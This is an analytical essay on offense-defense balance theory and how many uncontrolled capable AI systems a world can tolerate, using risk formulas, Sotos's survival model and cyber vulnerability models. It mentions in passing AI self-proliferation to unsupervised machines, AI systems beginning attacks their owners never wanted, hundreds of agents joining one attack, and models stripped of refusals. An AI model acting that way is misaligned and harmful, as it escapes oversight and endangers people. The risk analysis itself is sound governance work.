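# Offense-defense balance and how much AI proliferation a world can tolerate

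## What do "offense-defense balance" and "AI proliferation" mean?

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of international security, compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. Political scientists developed it in the 1970s to explain why war is more common in some periods than in others, and analysts have since applied it to computer security, biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). AI proliferation is the spread of capable AI systems to more holders through release, theft, copying or independent development. The two are related because a capable AI system can help its holder attack, and the resulting harm depends on how well everyone else can defend.

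### A ratio of costs

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A high ratio favors the defender. The Course Correct, a blog that applies this literature to AI and biotechnology, gives two hypothetical examples. If an invader must spend three times as much to seize half of a mountainous country as that country spends on defending it, the balance is 3:1. If attacking an exposed coast costs half as much as defending it, the balance is 1:2, which favors the attacker.

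The ratio measures how much each side must spend to cancel the other's effort. It does not determine who wins, since a defender can survive a balance of 1:2 by outspending the attacker ten to one, and a rich enough attacker can win at 3:1.

Stephen Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. By "easy" he meant easier than usual, since he thought conquering was almost never easier than defending. He described ten effects of easy conquest. Aggressors lose less and succeed more often, so even fairly peaceable states are tempted to attack. Fear causes many of the other effects. A state that cannot hold its borders wants buffer territory, resists its neighbors' gains more fiercely and hides its military plans, which makes agreements harder to reach and verify.

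The mechanism is clearest in his argument about striking first. Suppose one state has half its rival's forces, and a surprise attack would reverse the ratio. If conquest requires a 3-to-1 advantage, the weaker state gains little from its new 2-to-1 advantage. If 1.5 to 1 is enough, the surprise attack can win the war, and both governments have reason to attack early in a crisis.

Van Evera added that a mistaken belief in easy conquest produces the same dangers, and in his case studies of Europe, ancient China and the United States, the perceived balance mattered more than the real one. James Fearon, another political scientist, objected that easy conquest should make states more careful, because war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepted the logic but found very few policymakers who had reasoned that way. The evidence for the theory remains disputed. Sean Lynn-Jones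 reported in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001) that several scholars had tested versions of it against the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars and concluded that it failed.

### One balance or many

The main dispute about the concept is whether a single balance exists. In one version of the theory, the technology of a period sets one balance for the whole world. Cannons made castles easier to capture, and because new weapons spread quickly among the major powers, every state soon faced the same balance. Van Evera's version also includes geography, military doctrine, alliances and the popularity of governments. Critics replied that such a broad definition is nearly a tautology, since "conquest is easy" then covers nearly everything that might lead a state to attack.

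Keir Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, challenged the technological version, the common view that some inventions favor attack and others defense, by examining railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons. David Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, sets out the reasoning behind this challenge. Theorists had usually held that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders, but defenders also need mobility to rush reinforcements to a threatened point, and attackers need firepower to break through. Blagden himself concludes that the ease of an attack has no meaning outside its setting. The German army crossed land borders and took France with relative ease in 1940, but could not do the same across the English Channel.

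The balance depends on the attacker's goal as well as the setting. In the mountain example, the invader who faces a 3:1 ratio when taking half the country might face only 1:1 when taking all of it, because a small population cannot defend its whole territory at once. Each balance is therefore specific to an attacker, a defender, a means of attack and an objective. Lynn-Jones advised his colleagues to stop looking for "the" balance and accept that several exist, some of them regional or specific to a pair of states.

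Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, applied the argument to computer conflict, where many officials assumed that attackers had the advantage. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* and a shorter brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she argued that costs depend on skill and organization as well as technology. Large software systems contain so many flaws that defenders are unlikely to find every one before an attacker does. But defenders have full access to their own machines, and a well-run organization checks its code before release, scans for flaws and installs updates promptly. Slayton attributed most failures of cyber defense to poor management. If a bank and a small hospital run identical software, but the bank installs a fix within a day and the hospital takes three months, the hospital is much easier to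 attack.

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), a reply to the critic Brandon Valeriano, put the attackers' costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's in the tens of millions. Most of the attackers' spending went to intelligence, because wrecking centrifuges takes detailed knowledge of the machinery that engineers seldom keep on a computer. The worm set Iran's program back by less than three months. On cost alone the balance favored the defender by roughly ten to one, but the attack went ahead because both sides valued the nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. Slayton concluded that any useful measure of the balance must include what each side stands to gain. Valeriano called Stuxnet a probable outlier, which is a fair warning against generalizing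 from its cost ratio, though Slayton claimed that no general ratio exists.

On this point Slayton disagrees with Glaser and Kaufmann, who assumed that states make the best use of the technology and geography they have. Their assumption keeps incompetence from affecting the ratio. For AI it leaves out too much, because the defenders include hospitals, town councils and private individuals, few of whom will defend themselves optimally. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on export controls for frontier AI, applies Slayton's point by arguing that the balance shifts toward offense if the newest models cut attackers' costs faster than defenders', and back toward defense if defenders with early access can automate detection and repair at scale.

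The offense-defense balance is hard to measure. Lynn-Jones imagined a yearly exercise at a US Army training ground. The defending commander gets a fixed budget to buy forces at market prices, and the attacker's budget rises until the attacker wins, say, 70 percent of the time. The attacker's final budget is an index of the balance that can be compared from year to year, like a consumer price index. He thought it would still miss much of what decides real wars, such as skill and political judgment. Slayton is more doubtful about measuring the balance in cyber operations, because many breaches never become public and successful intruders rarely reveal the failed attempts that were part of their costs. An organizer of a National Security Agency exercise told her that the organizers did not record how many attempts a successful breach took. Her own Stuxnet figures are good only to an order of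 magnitude, which is precise enough to support a comparison of ten to one but not of three to two.

Forecasts for cyber conflict as a whole remain divided. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, found no consensus among scholars, though they lean toward an attacker's advantage. In *Deception and Detection*, Lennart Maschmeyer (2025) argued that AI helps defenders more, because defense relies on pattern recognition while attack requires creative deception. His argument depends on models being poor at deception, which researchers would have to recheck with each new generation.

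### From rival states to many holders

The classical theory deals with pairs of states, and each pair has two balances, one for each direction of attack. The Course Correct multiplies them. A balance of 3:1 in one direction and 1:6 in the other gives 1:2, which means both states have reason to prefer attack. Lone attackers make the analysis simpler because it is clear who is defending. In most other ways, defense becomes harder when AI spreads from a few states to many small holders.

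AI proliferation weakens deterrence. The threat of punishment does much to protect states from one another, and nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A state that conquers a nuclear power can expect its victim's surviving missiles in return, so most offense-defense theorists count nuclear weapons as a large advantage for defense, even though they do not physically block an invasion. But someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented server has no territory to retaliate against, and investigators may never learn who it was. An AI system acting by itself may have nothing that anyone knows how to threaten. Police and courts still deter many people, and governments that hold AI systems remain exposed to retaliation, but defenders must rely more on blocking attacks.

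The number of possible attackers also begins to matter. A government can study a handful of rivals one by one, but not a million people who have downloaded the same model. Nearly all of them will be harmless, but the defense has to hold against the rest. A defense that stops 99 attempts in 100 is excellent against an enemy who tries once a decade, yet it fails about once a year on average when there are a hundred attempts a year. This effect is separate from the one Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled, which is how the balance changes as attackers and defenders both invest more.

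An attacker may also need only one success. The think tank CNAS (2025) writes that attackers have traditionally had the advantage in computer security because defenders must secure a vast number of entry points, while an attacker needs to get in only once. It also judged that AI had, up to then, helped defenders more on balance. But getting into a network is much easier than causing a catastrophe, as the cost of Stuxnet shows, and defenders who notice an intruder can often still remove it. The idea that one success is enough applies much better to an engineered pandemic, because a single release of a pathogen that spreads between people could reach every country. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis concerns the extreme case, a technology that makes devastation close to certain unless governments have exceptional powers to prevent it.

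For these reasons, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats society as a whole as the defender. It adds that one AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another, which rules out a single verdict on AI. The same tool can also serve both sides within one field. Software for finding vulnerabilities, for example, may help both criminals and the people who fix those vulnerabilities (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

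An economic model of open release, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), expresses the balance in terms of harm to society instead of the cost of armies. Let α be the harm that one unit of AI capability does in an adversary's hands, and β the harm that one unit removes in a defender's hands. The exchange rate is then

ω = α / β

To stay level at ω = 2, society needs two more units of defensive capability for each unit adversaries gain. A high ω favors the attacker, but a high value of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio favors the defender.

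### Uncontrolled systems and control regimes

An uncontrolled capable system is an AI system that could give serious help in a large attack, or carry one out, and that no responsible party can monitor, restrict or withdraw. An example is a powerful model that a criminal group runs on its own server and has trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. The same model on its developer's servers does not qualify, even if some customers misuse it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, a company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit requests, close accounts, update the safeguards or shut the model down. The company can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine.

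Such copies come most easily from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which encode its abilities. When a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its weights, and the developer cannot recall them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this from open-source AI in the strict sense, which also requires the release of training data and code. The difference matters little for control, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

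OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is an example. In the company's own tests of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, it scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Many open-weight models are too weak to matter here. Nobody can take back the released copies of GPT-J, an early model with 6 billion parameters, but it could hardly give serious help in a large attack.

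AI can proliferate without anyone deciding to publish it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) names theft as one route, since intruders who copy a laboratory's unreleased software can build on it without assembling their own research staff. It also names self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself, possibly to machines where no one is in charge of them.

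A control regime is the set of laws, monitoring and enforcement that limits who can build, hold or use capable AI. A simple one might ban companies from publishing the weights of their most powerful models and send inspectors into large data centers to check. A stronger regime leaves fewer uncontrolled systems and intrudes more on everyone. It can also reduce safety in some ways, since defenders use open models too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* says open weights allow private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies, so it proposes withholding only the top tier of models.

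Too much proliferation could make some controls infeasible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of how far AI could spread before an "off switch", meaning the ability to halt dangerous AI development, stopped being feasible. The broader question is how many uncontrolled capable systems a world can contain before catastrophe becomes likely, given the resources that attack and defense require. Two related questions are how strong a control regime must be to keep the number below that limit, and whether better defenses could raise the limit.

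## How does the balance set the number of uncontrolled systems a world can absorb?

The number of uncontrolled capable systems a world can absorb depends on how often they take part in catastrophic attacks and how often those attacks succeed. Let N be the number of systems. The attempt rate, q, is the yearly chance that a given system begins a catastrophic attack or that someone uses it for one. The breach probability, s, is the chance that an attempt gets past all defenses. The offense-defense balance mainly affects s, because attackers with a given budget succeed more often where defense is expensive.

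### The tolerable number

In a given year, one system causes a catastrophe with probability qs and causes none with probability 1 − qs. If the systems act independently, all N of them get through the year without a catastrophe with probability (1 − qs)^N. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − qs)^N

When this chance is small, it is almost equal to Nqs. With 1,000 systems and qs equal to one in a million, the chance is 0.0009995 and Nqs is 0.001. The approximation is poor when the risk is high. With a million such systems, Nqs equals 1, which would mean certain catastrophe, but the actual chance is 63 percent.

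Suppose a society accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of at most r. Setting Nqs equal to r gives the tolerable number:

N ≈ r / (qs)

The table applies the formula with r = 0.001, or an average of one catastrophe every thousand years. The inputs are invented for illustration.

| Attempt rate (q) | Breach probability (s) | Tolerable number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100,000 |
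| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

If the world can absorb 1,000 uncontrolled systems, a hundredfold improvement in defense raises that number to 100,000. If attempts instead become a hundred times more frequent and defenses stay the same, the number falls to ten. Deterring nine attackers in ten has the same effect as blocking nine attempts in ten. Because errors in the estimates also multiply, an analyst whose best guess is 1,000 may be left with a very wide range. If the estimates of how often attempts occur and how often they succeed could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the analyst can say only that the tolerable number lies between 10 and 100,000.

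Someone also has to choose r. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit from US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. At that rate, an aircraft flying continuously would have one such failure in about 114,000 years, but a fleet of 10,000 would have one about every 11 years. A limit on each AI system would likewise let the total risk grow with the number of systems, so r has to apply to the whole world.

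Murray and colleagues break risk down in nearly the same way as the formula. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage from each success. The probability of success is also a product, because an attacker usually has to complete several steps. An attack with five steps, each with a 60 percent chance of working, succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 80 percent, the attack succeeds 33 percent of the time, and the tolerable number falls by about three quarters. If defenders make one unavoidable step ten times less likely to work, s falls tenfold. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson use a similar chain of probabilities for biological attacks.

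### Sotos's model of civilizational lifetime

The calculation has a published ancestor in the work of John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel. He first set out a two-parameter model in an astrobiology journal, as a possible reason why nobody has found alien civilizations. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, later applied it to AI. In the model, N people are able to end civilization, and each has the same yearly probability P of doing so. P combines the attempt rate and the breach probability in one number. Sotos did not set a yearly limit. He calculated the median survival time, the point by which a civilization has an even chance of having ended:

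median survival ≈ 0.693 / (NP)

He set P at one in a million. Median survival is then 3.8 years with 180,000 capable people and 251 years with 2,755. The limit of r = 0.001 used above corresponds to a median survival of 693 years.

Both values of N come from real counts, but neither count measures the ability to end civilization. As a proxy for people who could create a civilization-ending pathogen, Sotos used the about 180,000 people who published at least five papers between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. He then considered the objection that they would also need money for staff and equipment. If the project cost $1 billion, 2,755 people and families could have paid for it in 2021. N is therefore about 65 times larger if knowledge is the scarcer input than if money is.

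GCSP's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) forecasts that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will be able to cause new pandemics single-handedly. That is fewer people than Sotos's larger count, and most pandemics would not end civilization. Even so, if 30,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, its median survival time would be 23 years.

The behavioral parameter, P, has much weaker support than the counts. Sotos did not base his figure of one in a million on data, and he remarked that it was probably too low. Terrorism is a related behavior, and its frequency gives some sense of scale. *How big are risks from non state actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a database of terrorist attacks from 2010 to 2019 and found roughly one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide and one for every 3 million in Western countries.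 Sotos's figure lies between these rates.

But those are rates for all terrorism, and most terrorist attacks kill nobody. Suppose one attack in a thousand aimed to end civilization, and every such attempt succeeded. P would then be about one in a billion, and with 180,000 capable people, the median survival time would be about 3,850 years. The assumption about intent changes the answer a thousandfold, far more than the choice between scientists and billionaires.

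Airline pilots are a closer comparison in one respect, because each already has the means to kill many people. Intersec (2023), a security magazine, counted six airliner crashes that pilots caused deliberately in more than a billion commercial flights over 40 years. Assuming two pilots per flight and 300 flights a year for each pilot, that is about one deliberate crash per million pilot-years. However, airlines screen and supervise their pilots, and nobody does this for people who download a model. On the other hand, a pilot who crashes one aircraft is very far from wanting to end civilization.

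Torres (2016) argued in *Who would destroy the world?* that most terrorists and states would not want to destroy it, because their political goals require people to survive. The exceptions include apocalyptic sects, some extreme environmentalists and people who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

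Accidents also belong in the attempt rate. In an example from Torres, 500 people each hold a button that would destroy the world, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 99 percent. The attempt rate for AI likewise has to include systems that begin attacks their owners never wanted, and statistics on human violence are little help in estimating how often that would happen.

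### Several kinds of attack

A single AI system might help with attacks in several domains, such as software and biology. Each domain has its own attempt rate and breach probability. When the risks are small, they add up, and the tolerable number becomes

N ≈ r / (q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + ...)

Suppose that qs is 0.0000001 for cyberattacks and 0.000001 for biological attacks. With r = 0.001, the world can absorb about 909 systems. Improving cyber defense tenfold raises that number only to about 990, and perfect cyber defense would raise it only to 1,000. Improving biological defense tenfold instead raises it to 5,000. The worst-defended domain accounts for most of the sum, so spending on any other domain has little effect until that one improves. After the biological improvement, the two domains contribute equally, and further progress requires work on both.

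Sotos reached a similar conclusion by assuming the same P for every capable person. He found that the technology with the most people able to trigger a catastrophe accounts for nearly all the risk, and in 2021 he thought this was biotechnology. His version is a special case of the sum. When P varies between domains, a domain with fewer capable attackers can still account for most of the risk if its defenses are much worse.

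Plans that rely on defense alone have a serious problem because the weakest domain dominates the sum. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a future in which advanced AI reaches many actors, including terrorists, and defensive technology contains the damage. It is pessimistic because the defenses would have to work in every relevant domain, which it calls "a very strong requirement". The sum supports this, although imperfect defenses would suffice if they brought every domain's qs low enough for the expected number of systems.

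*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that technology with both civilian and military uses should spread widely if it favors defense, and should not spread if it favors offense on a catastrophic scale. This rule is easy to apply to a vaccine or a missile but hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can favor defense in one domain and offense in another. Unless developers can remove the dangerous abilities and keep the rest, releasing a model releases its abilities in every domain. The domain where offense could do the most harm then largely determines how many uncontrolled systems the world can absorb.

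### Copies, learning and unequal holders

The formula assumes that systems act independently. Copies of one model share the same training and the same flaws, and a single instruction or event could lead many of them to attack together, much as hundreds of OpenAI agents joined one attack in July 2026. Let c be the yearly chance that a shared cause sets off every copy at once. The yearly chance of catastrophe becomes approximately

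Nqs + c × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

With s = 0.1, the term in brackets is 0.65 for 10 copies, 0.995 for 50 and almost 1 for 1,000. If c is 0.001, the shared cause alone uses up the whole risk limit, and cutting the number of copies from 1,000 to 50 barely reduces that part of the risk. Under these conditions, limiting the number of copies matters less than finding the shared flaw before release. The risk from the shared cause is lower if the same defense would stop either every copy or none, because the bracketed term is then s, or 0.1, however many copies exist.

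If each system's average attempt rate stays the same, correlation lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe in a typical year, because it bunches the attempts into fewer years. But a shared cause can also raise that average without showing up in the systems' past behavior. Years of good behavior by a million copies may reveal little about how they would respond to an event that none of them has yet encountered.

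The attempt rate also depends on the breach probability. Murray and colleagues note that more attackers can be expected to try when success is more likely, but their calculations leave this link out. Suppose the breach probability doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and the attempt rate doubles in response. The tolerable number then falls from 1,000 to 250, whereas it would have fallen only to 500 if the attempt rate had stayed the same. Better defenses likewise discourage attempts, which raises the tolerable number by more than the lower breach probability would alone.

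A companion study of cyberattacks suggests that AI can change all the inputs together. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, from phishing to infrastructure sabotage. They estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage. The AI available at the time raised total risk in seven of the nine models, and no single factor explained most of the increase across the set.

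These estimates are tentative. Nine human experts supplied the figures for one model, and language models playing the role of experts supplied them for the other eight. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Data on attackers and their failed attempts are sparse, and the study recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions. Estimates of q are even less certain for catastrophes that have never happened than for ordinary cybercrime, which happens every day.

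The formula holds s constant, so it leaves out what defenders learn from failed attacks. On average, they will see nine failed attempts before the first success if s is 0.1, and 999 if it is 0.001. But they may wait a long time for those attempts. With 1,000 systems and q = 0.00001, attempts come only once a century on average, and if s is 0.1, the first has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. Defenders would then have to learn mostly from smaller attacks and exercises. Ordinary cyberattacks are frequent enough to give them plenty of practice, but attempts to cause a pandemic are not.

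Attackers learn too, and the cyber models leave out new defenses partly because attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner than defenders. Both sides are changing, so a fixed value of s describes the contest only at one point in time.

Holders also differ greatly in power. When each holder's yearly risk is below about 10 percent, Sotos corrects for this by counting a holder who is three times as dangerous as the standard one as three holders. If the world can tolerate 1,000 standard systems, five groups that are each 200 times as dangerous would reach that limit. In his example of 2,755 billionaires, giving one of them a 15 percent yearly chance of ending civilization cuts median survival from 251 years to 4.2. A raw count of downloads is therefore a poor guide to risk, because one well-equipped group could be more dangerous than thousands of hobbyists.

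The economic model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates sophisticated adversaries, who may steal an AI model or find a substitute, from opportunistic ones, who mostly cannot. Under its illustrative settings, a sophisticated adversary denied access to a model takes about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute. After two years, such an adversary has an 85 percent chance of having a substitute anyway, so releasing the model adds only 15 percent of its full value to that adversary's expected capability. An opportunistic attacker with no other source gains nearly all of the model's value. Release can therefore add many weak holders and few strong ones. The effect on total risk depends on whether the weak holders can still get past the defenses.

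Sotos calculates that if 3,000 people can already end civilization, adding a superintelligent AI with the same P as each of them shortens median survival by only 28 days. If 30,000 people can, the AI shortens it by less than seven hours. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that another dangerous system is harmless. While total risk is low, each new system adds the same amount, qs, to the yearly chance of catastrophe. The loss of time looks small because the 3,000 people have already reduced median survival to 231 years. The result also depends on giving the AI the same P as a person. Sotos calculates that an AI with a P of 5 percent per year would add as much risk as 50,000 of these people.

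### Harm that society can and cannot recover from

Whether a yearly limit is the right tool depends on whether society can recover from the harm. For recoverable harm, such as a costly attack on payment systems, it makes sense to weigh the expected loss against the benefits. If each successful attack does damage D, the expected yearly loss from one system is qsD. If qs is one in a million and the damage is $1 billion, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. A company that gains $20,000 a year from running an open model on its own machines gains far more than that, although other people may bear the losses. If the damage were $100 billion, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year and the system would not be worth having.

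If every system brings the same benefit and the same expected loss, the number of systems doesn't affect this comparison, and either all of them are worth having or none are. In practice, the benefit of each additional system probably shrinks as more people gain access, and the best number is reached when the next system's benefit no longer exceeds qsD. A shift toward defense can lower the expected loss because it makes harms both less likely and less severe, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

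*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies this kind of cost-benefit reasoning to scientific research, which brings benefits but may also help people engineer pathogens. In one of its tests, the return on science was about 5 percent lower if a dangerous period began immediately than if it began in 15 years. This modest difference did not change the paper's main conclusions.

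Averages of this kind are much less useful for harm that nobody can reverse. A society that loses $1 billion can earn it back in later years, but it cannot recover from extinction. Torres points out that people cannot respond to such a catastrophe after it happens, so they have to anticipate it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* accounts for irreversible harm by subtracting a separate one-time cost for expected losses that persist because nobody can recall a released model. The size of that cost is an input, however, so someone still has to decide how bad an irreversible loss would be.

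Irrecoverable risks also accumulate. At a constant yearly risk r, the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T

A yearly risk of 0.001 becomes 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. To keep the risk over a century to 1 percent, a society would need to limit the yearly risk to about 0.0001. With qs at one in a million, that would reduce the tolerable number of uncontrolled systems from 1,000 to 100. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) takes this reasoning to its extreme and argues that every spacefaring civilization destroys itself almost immediately, when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. That conclusion requires defenses to fail everywhere, and the arithmetic doesn't support so strong a claim.

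The same technology could cause either kind of harm, depending on how many attacks succeed together, so the two can be hard to tell apart in advance. According to the GCSP paper, even one pandemic virus with a fairly low death rate can do great damage, but someone who released many at once across travel hubs might threaten the stability of civilization.

Accumulation does not make catastrophe inevitable, because the yearly risk can fall. If it starts at 0.001 and halves every decade, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about 2 percent. With a fixed number of uncontrolled systems, this would require qs to halve every decade. If the number of systems doubled every decade, qs would have to fall by three quarters each decade.

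## Does AI that strengthens both sides favor attack or defense?

The same AI can help both attackers and defenders, so qs may rise or fall as AI improves. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that equal improvement tends to help attackers at first and defenders later, provided that defenders can eventually cover almost every point of attack. In its model, better tools count as extra investment in a conflict, so a program that finds flaws ten times faster has the same effect as hiring ten times as many people to look for them.

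### Contest success functions

A contest success function gives the result that an attacker can expect from any pair of investments. If the attacker invests A and the defender invests D, expected success is

E[S] = F(A, D)

Success could mean the territory an army takes or the number of working exploits a hacker obtains. A fixed ratio such as 3:1 implies that if $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defense, then $6 million offsets $2 million, and so on at every scale. The function does not require this assumption. Garfinkel and Dafoe held the ratio of the two investments constant and calculated how well the attacker does as both grow.

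Scale can matter for defenses such as a border wall. Invaders can walk around half a wall, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much as half of one. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its 1940 invasion to exploit the gap.

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, and only a limited force fits at each point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker fills as many points to capacity as it can. The table uses their example, in which the front has ten points, each point has room for one unit of force, and the attacker needs a 2-to-1 advantage to break through.

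| Size of each army | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

When each army has one unit, the defender has only a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker loses 0.2 units beating the defenders at one point and gets the other 0.8 through. When each army has five units, the defender has half a unit at each point, and the attacker cannot fit enough force at any one point to win. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the Normandy landings of 1944, when Allied deception made Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites. If both sides had had much larger armies, Germany could have defended each site more comfortably.

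Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The software contains N flaws, and each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort. As long as neither side has found them all, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side, with equal effort, finds a share p of them. The attacker finds 100p flaws but can use only those the defender missed, which leaves 100p(1 − p).

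| Share each side finds (p) | Attacker finds | Defender has also found | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98 | about 1 |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

These averages understate how thorough the defense has to be when an attack needs only one flaw. At p = 0.9 the attacker almost certainly has at least one usable flaw. At p = 0.99 the chance is still 63 percent, and it falls below 10 percent only when each side finds about 99.9 percent of the flaws. The chance of a breach can therefore stay high long after the balance has started to move toward defense. If an attack needs any two flaws, the chance at p = 0.99 drops to 26 percent. *The zero-days are numbered*, a 2026 post by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, describes attackers trying to combine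 a flaw in the code that displays web pages with another in the barrier that isolates each site.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same rise and fall in the attacker's advantage wherever attackers can exploit gaps in coverage, defenders can eventually cover every point fully, and full coverage of a point stops attacks there. They doubt that missile defense qualifies, because interceptors sometimes miss and would probably get in one another's way if there were too many in the sky. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor that works 80 percent of the time, ten missiles produce two hits on average and a hundred produce twenty, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought swarms of defending drones were more likely to cover everything, though they were far from certain.

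### Whether the flaws run out

In the software model, nobody adds new flaws during the search, but companies change their software constantly. Suppose new code adds 100 flaws a year, and each year defenders find 90 percent of all the flaws present. About 11 then remain at the end of each year. If AI triples the amount of new code and the rate of flaws stays the same, about 33 remain, and defenders would have to find more than 96 percent to get back to 11. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, security expert Bruce Schneier expects some future software to consist of short-lived programs that AI continually writes, changes and deletes, alongside traditional software.

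Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied the same problem for attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick a model into misbehaving. They proved that defenders eventually cover a finite set of attacks if testing always has at least some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack, and if repairs work and last. If the set keeps growing without limit, defenders can still eventually cover any particular attack, but they may never have all of them covered at once.

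Their results also show how much defenders gain by repairing a whole family of flaws at once. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, and each test tries one at random. If each repair blocks only the attack the test found, defenders need about 519 tests on average to block all 100. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, they need about 29. Programming languages that rule out common kinds of error work in a similar way, although Mozilla says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

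Software can also have too many flaws to find them all, even if no new ones are added. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models discovery with a power law, in which the rate of new finds keeps falling but some flaws surface only after a very long time. In its scenarios, a system with more creative methods finds more flaws than one that only works faster, and it keeps finding them. This leaves more flaws for defenders to repair and for attackers to exploit.

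Experience in 2026 gives some support to the more hopeful view. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to search Firefox for flaws. Mozilla said it had not seen any kind of flaw that only people could find, and that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model did. It concluded that "the defects are finite." But Firefox has a modular design that people can understand, and Mozilla warned that AI-written code might become too complex for people to follow.

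*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay by Timothée Chauvin on AI and hacking, estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they examined. Chauvin calls this figure a best guess, and it does not cover code that nobody has examined. If attackers and defenders each independently found 75 percent, the formula would leave attackers about 19 usable flaws in every 100, which is below the peak of 25 but about twice the number when each side finds 10 percent.

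### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Attackers and defenders who use the same AI may not search independently. Before AI tools were common, different researchers seldom seemed to find the same flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) cites early estimates of 1 to 9 percent for the rate of rediscovery, and later work that put it higher. By April 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel were seeing much more overlap. Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, another developer who handles these reports, as saying that duplicates now arrived daily, which had never happened before.

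Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted that automated tools might increase the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find, which would help defenders. If each side independently finds half of 100 flaws, the attacker can use the 25 that the defender missed. If the defender's half includes 80 percent of what the attacker found, the attacker can use only ten.

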